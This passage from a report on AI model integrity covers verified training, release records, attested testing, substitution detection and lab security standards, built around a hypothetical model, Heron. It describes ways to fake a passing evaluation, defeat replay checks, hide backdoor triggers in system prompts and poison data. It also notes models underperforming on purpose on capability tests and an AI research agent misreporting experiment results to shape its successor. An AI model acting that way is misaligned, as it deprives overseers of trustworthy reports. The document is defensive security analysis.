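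| Proof of training data | Ordered data and checkpoints | A verifier with access to both | About 100 million parameters in Liu and Sharma's comparison | Fairly low | The trainer added no unlisted data |
| Training Witnesses | Signed fingerprint of every update | A program beside the training job; then anyone with the certificate | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The trainer can't forge the signing program's work |
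| Optimistic verification | Hashes of checkpoints; rounding choices | An auditor, then a judge | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning only | A full second run for each audit | A capable auditor is willing to challenge the trainer |
| Cryptographic proof (*zkDL*) | Commitments to data and weights; a proof of the updates | Anyone | About 10 million parameters | Up to a second per update at that size | The cryptography is sound |
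| Trusted hardware (Aguirre and Millet) | Hashes of software, code, data and final weights | Anyone with the certificate | A fine-tuning demonstration | No figure published with the demonstration | Nobody has compromised the security chip |

Random replay looks like the most practical method for a lab that wants to check its own training runs now, because it adds only modest extra time and Liu and Sharma have tested it on models of a useful size. The lab could run the signing program on attested hardware instead of relying on scrambled code. However, a test at two billion parameters is still far below frontier scale, and the method would have to check a much larger share of updates to catch tampering confined to a few of them.

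### Correct training on bad data

An auditor who repeats a training run can confirm that the lab used the inputs it declared, but not that those inputs were good. If the bribed engineer's example answers are in Heron's declared dataset, an exact repeat will still produce the lab's weights, and any certificate or cryptographic proof will still be valid.

An auditor can be certain which data a model learned from but may not recognize what the model learned from it, as the Phantom Transfer experiments showed. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but they go too far in arguing that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present.

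Verified training rules out data that the lab never declared, so investigators have a complete list of the training data to search when a model misbehaves. If they find a bad file that entered late in training, the lab could return to the last checkpoint before it and continue without the file. With checkpoints as frequent as OPEN-1B's, the lab would repeat fewer than 100 of the steps that came before the file.

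## Whether the model that was tested is the model being served

Repeating a training run can confirm which weights Heron's lab produced, but not what the lab serves to customers. A safety report describes the served system only if the testers examined the same weights, system prompt, filters and settings. If the release team loosened a filter after the tests, the report would still be accurate about the tested system, but customers would be using a different one.

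### What a test result refers to

Readers of an old software audit can use hashes and version numbers to identify exactly which program it covered, but a hosted model's name refers to whatever the company is running for that user at that moment. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a safety claim "bound" if later readers can work out which system it describes. A claim can stop being bound without any deception, for example when a company updates a filter or tries a new version on some of its users.

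OpenAI has offered customers a partial remedy: each answer comes with a code, the system fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes by sending the same prompt, with fixed settings, to six OpenAI model names. The steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers.

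A customer therefore can't use the code to confirm that last month's test still applies. OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the code covers, and a new code may only mean a different kind of server, so the results don't show that the company kept changing its models. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

### A release record

The lab can do much better because it knows what it is running. It can write a release record that links the test results to one exact configuration and to the people who approved it. The table shows what Heron's record might contain.

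| Entry | What the lab records | Mistake or attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the file that goes to the servers | Testing one file and shipping another |
| Prompt, filters, thresholds and routing | One hash for the complete set | Loosening a filter after the tests |
| Serving software | Version and default settings | A new default that changes the answers |
| Tests | Hashes of the questions and scoring programs; every result, including failures | Reporting a score from an easier test |
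| Intended behavior | What should differ from the last version | Approving an update without knowing its purpose |
| Approvals | Two names, signed over all the entries above | Reusing an old approval for a new version |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend a two-person rule for deployments and an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. They also recommend running automated tests at every checkpoint, not only the last, and signing the results together with the training settings and data sources. These records would help investigators find the stage at which a model's behavior changed.

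They also point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. A poisoned Heron could pass every test, then misbehave for every user after a one-line edit to its system prompt. This is a strong reason to put the prompt in the same record as the weights.

A mismatched hash doesn't prove that someone tampered with compressed weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that untampered copies can differ when different systems compress the same signed weights. A checker can instead accept copies that differ by no more than the largest difference seen between untampered ones. This way, the researchers caught every copy in which they had moved at least 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step. But they spread those changes evenly, and an attacker who chose the weights carefully might need to change fewer. Heron's lab can avoid the problem by compressing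 the weights once, then testing and signing the compressed file. A company that downloads an open model and compresses it itself has to run its own tests.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of chatbots based on people's votes on their answers. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but submitted a different version of the model to the ranking. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

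Meta had labeled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the label was correct and that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions. But readers had no indication that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. They showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it, AI News reported.

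Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimized this one for conversation. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had almost no part in the project, so he may have been passing on what colleagues told him. According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined Meta's generative AI organization, which changed who was in charge but did not itself set a new rule about testing.

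LMArena changed its rules gradually. A mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* doesn't require the tested and released models to match. Under the policy dated April 30, 2026, Arena will list a model shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

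The written confirmation still relies on the developer's word. Another rule gives better protection. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. But the developer can choose the system prompt for Arena's tests of a public model, so the model could be tested with instructions that its ordinary users don't get.

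### The GPT-4o update

The failure behind OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was in what the tests measured and how the company weighed the results. There is no sign that OpenAI tested one version and released another, so a release record would probably have shown that the tested and released models matched.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the update partly by how trial users rated its answers. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore influence both the training and the trial, which made the trial a poor check for sycophancy.

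Some expert testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI released it because trial users liked it. The company later called that decision "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good, and give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early trial for some launches and promised to announce even subtle updates.

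Heron's release record should therefore include testers' doubts and the reason somebody overruled them. If it listed only scores, a later investigator would see that the model had passed but not know that anyone had objected.

### How an evaluation system can give a false result

Somebody who wants a bad model released can tamper with the test set, the scores or the choice of model under test. Suppose Heron passes only if it answers no more than 2% of 1,000 dangerous requests, and it answers 40, or 4%. If somebody deletes 25 of those 40 requests from the test set, the failure rate drops to 15 in 975, or about 1.5%, and Heron passes. A change to the scoring program could have the same effect. The test system might also load an older, safer version of Heron, either through tampering or because somebody typed the wrong file name.

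Test results can be misleading even without an intruder. A developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Hashing the weights doesn't detect either problem, because the lab tested the same file it serves.

The lab can add some protection with little effort. It can record the test set's hash before testing begins, keep the people who trained Heron from editing the tests, and save every answer so that another team can rescore some of them. If somebody had altered 5% of the scores, a random sample of 60 answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered score. If another model does the grading, the lab should also record that model's weights and instructions. These measures work best against one dishonest employee or one stolen account. Outsiders have less reason to be reassured by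 them, since the lab controls the tests, the saved answers and the second team.

### Tests on attested hardware

An outside auditor would be more convincing, but a developer may refuse to hand over its weights, and the auditor may want to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for two parties who don't trust each other. It uses hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running:

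1. A protected environment on a server proves which testing software it has loaded.
2. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program.
3. The software hashes everything, runs the test in isolation, and publishes a signed statement in a transparency log that links those hashes to the score.
4. When customers use the model, another protected environment checks that the weights match the logged hash before it loads them. It then signs a statement with each answer that names the model and its score.

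The last step connects the test to the service. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on Llama 3.1 8B, which they compressed to 4-bit numbers to fit in the protected memory. They ran three tests of 500 prompts each, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic answers. The system ran on Amazon's general-purpose processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU setup. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

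The paper puts the cost of the protected system at 2.2 times that of an unprotected processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure seems too low, because the paper lists prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the protected system and $0.12 for the GPU, which is about 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of the unprotected processor relative to the GPU instead. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with protected memory. As of 2025, though, that protection didn't extend across several GPUs, and a frontier model needs many.

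For convenience, the design lets a developer have the auditor test a compressed model and then serve the full one, with signed proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. This weakens the design because the two can behave differently. The compressed model got 51.4% of the general knowledge questions right, and the full model on the GPU got 58.9%. The researchers attribute the gap to compression and a difference in how much text each model could take in. A lab worried about tampering should test the version it will serve. The choice of test questions also matters, since GPT-4o would have passed an attested test that had no questions about flattery.

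### Checking a service while it runs

Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodic hash checks, which can catch an intruder who swaps Heron's weights after release. If a server checks only when it starts, a later swap could go undetected until the next restart, while an hourly check would limit that to an hour. The check should also cover the copy in the machine's memory, because an intruder may change that copy without touching the file on disk. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have hardware enforce the comparison, since an intruder who controls the server's software could make it report the expected hash.

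Even when the weights are right, faults elsewhere in the service can make a model's answers worse. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults degraded Claude's answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation" that users were reporting.

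The second episode came in March and April 2026, when three changes to the software around the model made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, worse. One of them changed how much effort the model put into reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights hadn't changed and that each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company had fixed all three by April 20.

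Nobody had tampered with the model in either case, but a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Heron's lab could catch more of these problems by regularly sending a fixed set of test questions through the same apps and interfaces that customers use. It would need to use ordinary accounts in several regions, because a change may reach only some users.

### Attested serving and its physical limits

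Apple already uses attestation to let customers' devices check the software on its servers. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple built the system mainly for privacy, but the same check makes it difficult to secretly run altered software for one customer.

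A similar service for Heron could cover the weights, prompt and filters, and any change to them would produce a different report. Ristea and Mavroudis caution that attestation doesn't protect customers from a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Apple designs the phones, the servers and the software that checks them, so its customers still have to place considerable trust in Apple. The public log helps because it leaves evidence that outsiders can examine.

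Physical access is also a problem, because the company being examined usually has the machines in its own building. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to keep out physical attackers, but they also cite published attacks on protected hardware. Some of these attacks recover secrets from side effects of a computation, and others interfere with how the machine addresses its memory. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false report about what software the chip was running. The manufacturer could revoke the key once somebody discovered the theft, but customers would have reason to doubt earlier reports signed with it.

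An auditor could repeat a test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that breaking any one type of chip could then expose the weights and the test questions.

### Testing what a service returns

Most companies don't offer attested serving, so researchers have looked for ways to identify a model from its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test in which an auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

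In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used these methods to test 24 models offered by three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a check can provide evidence that a model was substituted but can't prove which model answered or what the seller intended.

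A company that replaces only some answers is much harder to detect. Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, and a test has to tolerate those differences. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

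*API-TAIL* tested this method on 26 honest services running two open models. With 200 requests per audit, it wrongly flagged any one service at most 6.9% of the time, and usually far less. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected nothing in the main short-answer trials. But in one setup, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. A tampered copy of Heron would probably be even closer to the original.

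Some tests also react to changes of settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives these rates for one method, based on 80 answers per audit:

| Change to the service | Share of audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| A different model | 78% |
| Same model, least versus most reasoning effort | 61% |
| Same model, always choosing the likeliest word | 60% |
| Same model, much more random word choice | 30% |
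| Same model, slightly different randomness | 8% |

The audit had a 61% alarm rate for changes in reasoning effort, which makes the paper's claim that it is specific to swapped models hard to accept. Those alarms are still useful for checking whether a safety test still applies, because reasoning effort is part of what the testers examined. Similarly, when a service added its own system prompt, *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

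*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that try to avoid detection by sometimes swapping in another model at random or by evading benchmarks. A provider that recognizes an auditor's questions could send only those to the genuine model, so the questions need to look like ordinary traffic.

### Replaying individual answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can make a stricter check. Chatbots usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but software generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give the auditor the seed and check whether the trusted copy would have chosen the same tokens. More than 98% matched in honest runs, and small rounding differences explained the rest. With 300 tokens, the method ranked a model compressed to 4 bits as more suspicious than an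 honest one more than 99.9% of the time. It had more trouble detecting a slight change in randomness when the service and the auditor used different GPUs.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor can often remove the rounding differences too. Repeated runs gave identical numbers when the type of GPU, the software, the compression format and the number of requests in the batch stayed the same. Only a few programs for compressed models behaved unpredictably. Most of these conditions rarely change, so a lab would mainly have to record the batch size, one extra number each time the model runs.

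Saving some of the internal numbers a model computes as it answers, then replaying a sample of answers to check them, could help Heron's lab detect tampering that tests of text are likely to miss. The secretly loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built wrote almost the same ordinary text as the originals, but their internal numbers would differ slightly. If an intruder's copy answered 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from that copy.

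A dishonest company could still defeat a check of internal numbers alone. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it could write an answer by any means, run the approved model over the finished text, and submit the numbers from that run. Checking the seed as well leaves much less room for this, because the approved model would have to choose nearly the same words given that seed. A cryptographic proof would give stronger assurance, but one system they cite needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or more than nine days for a 300-token answer.

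Replay also requires the weights. Anyone can use it to check a company that serves an open model, but for a closed model like Heron, the lab would have to give an auditor a copy of the weights or let the auditor work inside its systems.

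## Security levels proposed for frontier labs

Hashes, signatures and replay checks depend on keys, logs and machines that an attacker could also target. How well a lab must protect them depends on who is attacking, since defenses that stop a hobbyist may barely delay an intelligence service. The research organization RAND has proposed the best-known scale for matching a lab's defenses to its attackers. RAND designed the scale to prevent theft, so only some of its measures help against tampering.

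### RAND's attackers and levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to a lab's weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and seizing a building by military force, and attackers have used nearly all of them against real targets. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and 14 senior people at frontier AI companies. With their help, it scored how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defenses.

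The scores helped determine which security level each defense belongs to. For example, eight of the vectors are probably too difficult for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a lab needs defenses against them only at the two highest levels. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures that also make tampering harder |
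|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access limited by role; a log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Security reviews of suppliers; standards for writing secure software |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Approval from several people for sensitive access; frequent comparison of systems with a known good configuration |
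| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A list of approved programs, with all others blocked; SLSA Level 3 for all software; code audits of hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

The higher levels also need more redundancy, because a strong attacker will probably get past some of the defenses. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

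Most of the 38 vectors would suit a tamperer as well as a thief, so a lab that moves up RAND's scale also becomes harder to tamper with. Two clear exceptions are model extraction and model distillation, which copy a model by studying its answers and leave the lab's own copy unchanged. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for stopping insiders. RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks for a lab at SL2, and SL2 has no defenses designed for them, so a lab worried about somebody like the ByteDance intern should aim for at least SL3.

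RAND left out training-data poisoning because a thief is unlikely to need it, and it acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity was a separate task. Several of its measures do little except restrict copying. At SL3, researchers use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, but a researcher allowed to fine-tune Heron through that software could still give the model a backdoor. Comparing systems with a known good configuration does check integrity. It would reveal altered software and settings, but not a poisoned dataset.

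### The draft standard for SL5

RAND offered its levels as a guide, not as a standard for certifying labs. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is trying to write a standard for the top level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They thank security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic for their contributions, but note that those people don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

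The draft describes an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their knowledge is years ahead of what is public, and they can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a lab's models to be worth more for internal research than for sale, which would give other states a strong reason to steal them or to hold the lab back.

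Unlike RAND's framework, the draft aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. It also covers the data that goes into models, because an attacker could use that data to plant a backdoor. Version 0.1 includes only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions will add many others. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, which many high-security organizations already follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the same approach until there is a dedicated standard for AI data centers.

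Suppose Heron became so capable that its lab decided it needed SL5 protection. The lab would train and use Heron on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights and every system that works on them directly would be in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of that network within a single facility. All the network's equipment would be in rooms built to US government specifications for handling secret intelligence. The lab would ban wireless devices there and require at least two authorized people to be present at all times.

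The lab couldn't sell access to Heron over the internet from this network. It would have to run another copy elsewhere, and that copy's system prompt and safety filters would not have the same protection. RAND likewise concluded that serving customers at SL5 would take more research and development. The draft therefore covers a model's development much better than its public use.

### Which controls work against tampering

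The draft's controls vary widely in how much they protect against tampering. The ratings in this table are judgments based on what each control requires.

| Control | Effect on theft | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Strong; copying the weights takes too long | None on changes coming in |
| Shielding against radio emissions | Stops equipment from leaking information | Very little |
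| Signed code only | Blocks unapproved copying tools | Strong against unapproved code; none against harmful code that the lab has approved |
| Dual authorization | Stops a thief acting alone | Stops a tamperer acting alone, if the lab applies the rule to the right actions |
| Screening of outside data | Helps if the data contains an attack meant to steal | The main defense against poisoned data, but unreliable |
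| Personnel tiers | Make it harder to plant or recruit a thief | Make it harder to plant or recruit a tamperer |
| Secure AI chips | Protect weights while the chip is using them | Stop altered chip software from running |

The difference is clearest in the limit on outgoing data, which hardware at the edge of the enclave would enforce. If Heron's weights took up 140 gigabytes and the limit were 10 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take more than five months, even if nobody noticed. The limit doesn't apply to incoming data. Even if it did, the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would total less than two megabytes and get through in about three minutes.

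The rule on signed code directly addresses tampering. An enclave would run only programs that the lab had tested and signed, and the AI chips would check the signatures themselves. Engineers couldn't use interactive coding tools there, so an intruder with a stolen login couldn't open a session and edit the weights.

The lab would choose which actions require dual authorization, also called the two-person rule, though Thiergart and colleagues emphasize those involving the protected models or their cryptographic keys. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people would have to come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. The lab could enforce the rule by splitting a key between them so that neither could act alone. The draft doesn't specifically mention changes to datasets or data filters, which Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve. A lab concerned about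 poisoning should require dual authorization for those changes too.

Outside data would arrive in a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Automated tools would screen it for poison and other attacks on AI models, and hold back anything suspicious. This would apply to training text, test questions, code, settings files, images and sound. The draft's overview implies that people would review all incoming data, but the detailed control requires them to review only a sample of what the tools hold back. Sampling is understandable, because if the tools flagged one document in 10,000 from a collection of 10 billion, there would be a million to read. Poison the tools missed, however, would enter the lab without human review. Data made inside the network, such as the answers Heron writes during reinforcement learning, would not go through staging.

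The lab would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights, based on the person's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. All staff would fill in a background form modeled on the US government's security clearance form. The lab would also interview people in the top two levels and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest. A hired rater or data engineer could poison Heron's training data without having access to the weights, so the lab would have to decide whether to count access to training data when it assigns levels.

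### The system-integrity controls

Thiergart and colleagues include five controls under the heading of system and information integrity:

- The lab treats poisoned data and attempts to get around a model's safety rules as malicious code, so it scans for them, updates its detectors and alerts staff.
- Staff keep samples of the attacks they catch and study how they work. They also record which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so that they can screen it again when the detector improves.
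- Each AI chip checks its own startup software and keeps a record that other machines can verify.
- The chip accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker controls the computer around it.
- The chip runs only signed code, and the lab continuously verifies the chips' reports and keeps a log that would reveal tampering.

The rule to rescreen old data is particularly sensible because labs often use data for years, and a detector built in 2028 may detect a kind of poison that nobody knew about in 2026.

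Much of version 0.1 of the standard still concerns theft. Its guidance on signed code is mostly about preventing an attacker from combining several harmless operations into one that leaks data. None of the five controls requires a hash or signature for the weights, a record of which data produced them, or a check that the lab is running the same model it tested, so a lab could meet all five without checking whether somebody had swapped one checkpoint for another. The full standard will draw on existing government security baselines, which may add general checks on files.

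The draft also postpones measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI models. Thiergart and colleagues recognize such models as a kind of insider threat and argue that many defenses against states would also work against these models. That is reasonable for signed code and isolated networks, but background checks and locked doors do nothing about a model that the lab itself has deployed inside the network.

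### Research code outside the enclaves

The draft lets code that people haven't fully reviewed run in the wider isolated network, outside the Weight Enclaves, because fully reviewing every experiment would make research very slow. One main use would be automated research, in which a protected model writes and runs experiments. The experiments would run on confined machines with few permissions, so harmful code couldn't reach the weights directly.

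An AI agent could still influence the next model through the results it reports. Suppose an agent compares two data filters for Heron and reports that the worse one is better. Engineers then write clean code for that filter, test it, sign it and install it in the enclave. Every control has worked, but Heron's successor will learn from data that the better filter would have removed. To catch this, somebody would have to repeat important experiments independently before the lab acted on the results. A separate team could do this for the few results that change how the lab trains its main models, without slowing down other experiments.

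### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can keep out a foreign intelligence service's recruits, because companies can't search the records that governments can. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. They are also unsure whether labs in states such as California and Illinois could legally monitor staff as closely as the draft requires.

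Under the draft, a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager could certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any real assurance. It would give very little against an executive who wanted to tamper with a model, since the person signing the certificate would probably work for that executive. RAND's 38 attack vectors include access that an organization's own leaders have approved, but neither framework gives an outsider the final decision.

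For tampering, the most serious gap is in detecting poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and that nobody knows whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. The draft requires labs to invest in research, but until that research succeeds, the control that most directly addresses poisoning will probably fail against the attacker the standard is meant to stop.

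The limits on moving data also make it hard to train a model across several sites. Each Weight Enclave must fit within one facility, and enclaves can't connect to one another over a network. Anything too big for the outgoing limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, but training across sites requires exchanging weight updates far more often than that allows. If Heron's training took 100,000 steps and a courier delivered the updates from one step each day, the run would last 274 years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of reinforcement learning might work with daily exchanges, but they call this speculative. They would reconsider the ban on network connections if someone could show that encrypted links between sites were safe enough.

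### The dispute over cost and speed

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no defense would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a lab could accept all the inconvenience of SL5 and still fail to stop the attacker SL5 was designed for, although it would be much better protected against everyone else.

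They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over limiting outgoing data. Supporters thought this would be very effective and barely affect legitimate work, and critics thought the reverse. In general, the most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

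The hardware may not be ready either. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to do this independently. The chips' makers also don't promise protection against physical attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues reply that these difficulties are a reason to start early. Chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins, and a lab can't easily turn an ordinary data center into a shielded one. Thiergart and colleagues don't expect labs to work under these rules now. They want labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The talk *Security* (2025) described a similar goal of three years, so the target date has moved little, if at all.

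Starting early works well for buildings and chips, because a lab can choose a suitable site and ask its suppliers for better chips without making its researchers give up their usual tools. It works less well for vetting and poison detection, where an early start doesn't guarantee a solution. It also doesn't address the drawbacks of using SL5 once it exists. A lab that adopted SL5 alone would work more slowly than its competitors, and might put off the decision until it was too late.

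The schedule is tight even if everything goes well. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology predicts on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that SL5 will probably arrive after such automation unless something changes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND study, therefore proposes a national program to speed up the work. The proposal covers malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

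The argument about cost applies less to tampering than to theft. Shielded rooms, couriers with encrypted drives and limits on outgoing data are among the most expensive or disruptive measures, and they mainly prevent spying and copying. A lab doesn't need new buildings to require signed code, two approvals for dataset changes and hash checks on its weights. These measures would not stop the attacker that the SL5 draft describes, but they would stop many weaker ones, and the lab could adopt them before 2028.

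### The missing scale for integrity

Banerjee and Aarne found no integrity framework that, like RAND's, maps the threats, defines a set of levels and gives concrete advice on defenses. None appears to have been published since, and the closest candidates measure something else.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's approach. It identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five new security levels for keeping research techniques secret. Its central principle is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. This could make tampering easier to hide, because a researcher who sees only one part of Heron's training may not notice that another part looks wrong. A lab that follows this advice should make sure that some reviewers can still see the whole process.

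*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit can establish. It recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Readers could use these levels to judge how far to trust an auditor who found no tampering at Heron's lab, but the levels don't specify how the lab should prevent it. NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 controls to AI systems, and organizations can choose whether to use the adapted controls. None of SLSA's levels for software builds requires a complete record of training data.

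RAND's method would also be hard to apply to integrity. Its scale works because stealing weights from a better-defended lab generally takes a more capable attacker. Poisoning doesn't follow that pattern, because an amateur with a website can publish text that a lab collects, however well the lab guards its buildings. The amateur may have a better chance of influencing the model than a skilled hacker who tries to break in. An integrity scale might therefore need separate ratings for data, training, release and serving, because a lab could be strong at one stage and weak at another.

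There is also less evidence to build on, because few cases of tampering with AI models are public, whereas RAND could check most of its attack vectors against known break-ins. Banerjee suspects in a newsletter post that victims of sabotage often keep quiet. Staged attacks could supply some of the missing evidence. Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to test labs' infrastructure and private security companies to try to poison frontier models. The results would show which defenses fail against which attackers. RAND had to estimate this before it could define its levels.

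## What developers have promised and what governments require

There is no agreed scale for integrity, so each lab decides what to promise about tampering, and governments decide how much to enforce. Their documents mostly cover theft, dangerous uses of a model, and models that misbehave on their own. When unauthorized modification appears at all, it is often in the same sentence as theft.

### Developers' safety frameworks

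Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strongest language about tampering is in the recommendations. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the model's developer should have to show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing or modifying it. Anthropic expects this to require security close to RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state hackers.

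For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic's recommendations also cover insiders. Anthropic advises developers to account for unauthorized modification of their models and for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products. It says developers will probably need controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access. Forethought similarly called for security that could withstand senior executives. But Anthropic says of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

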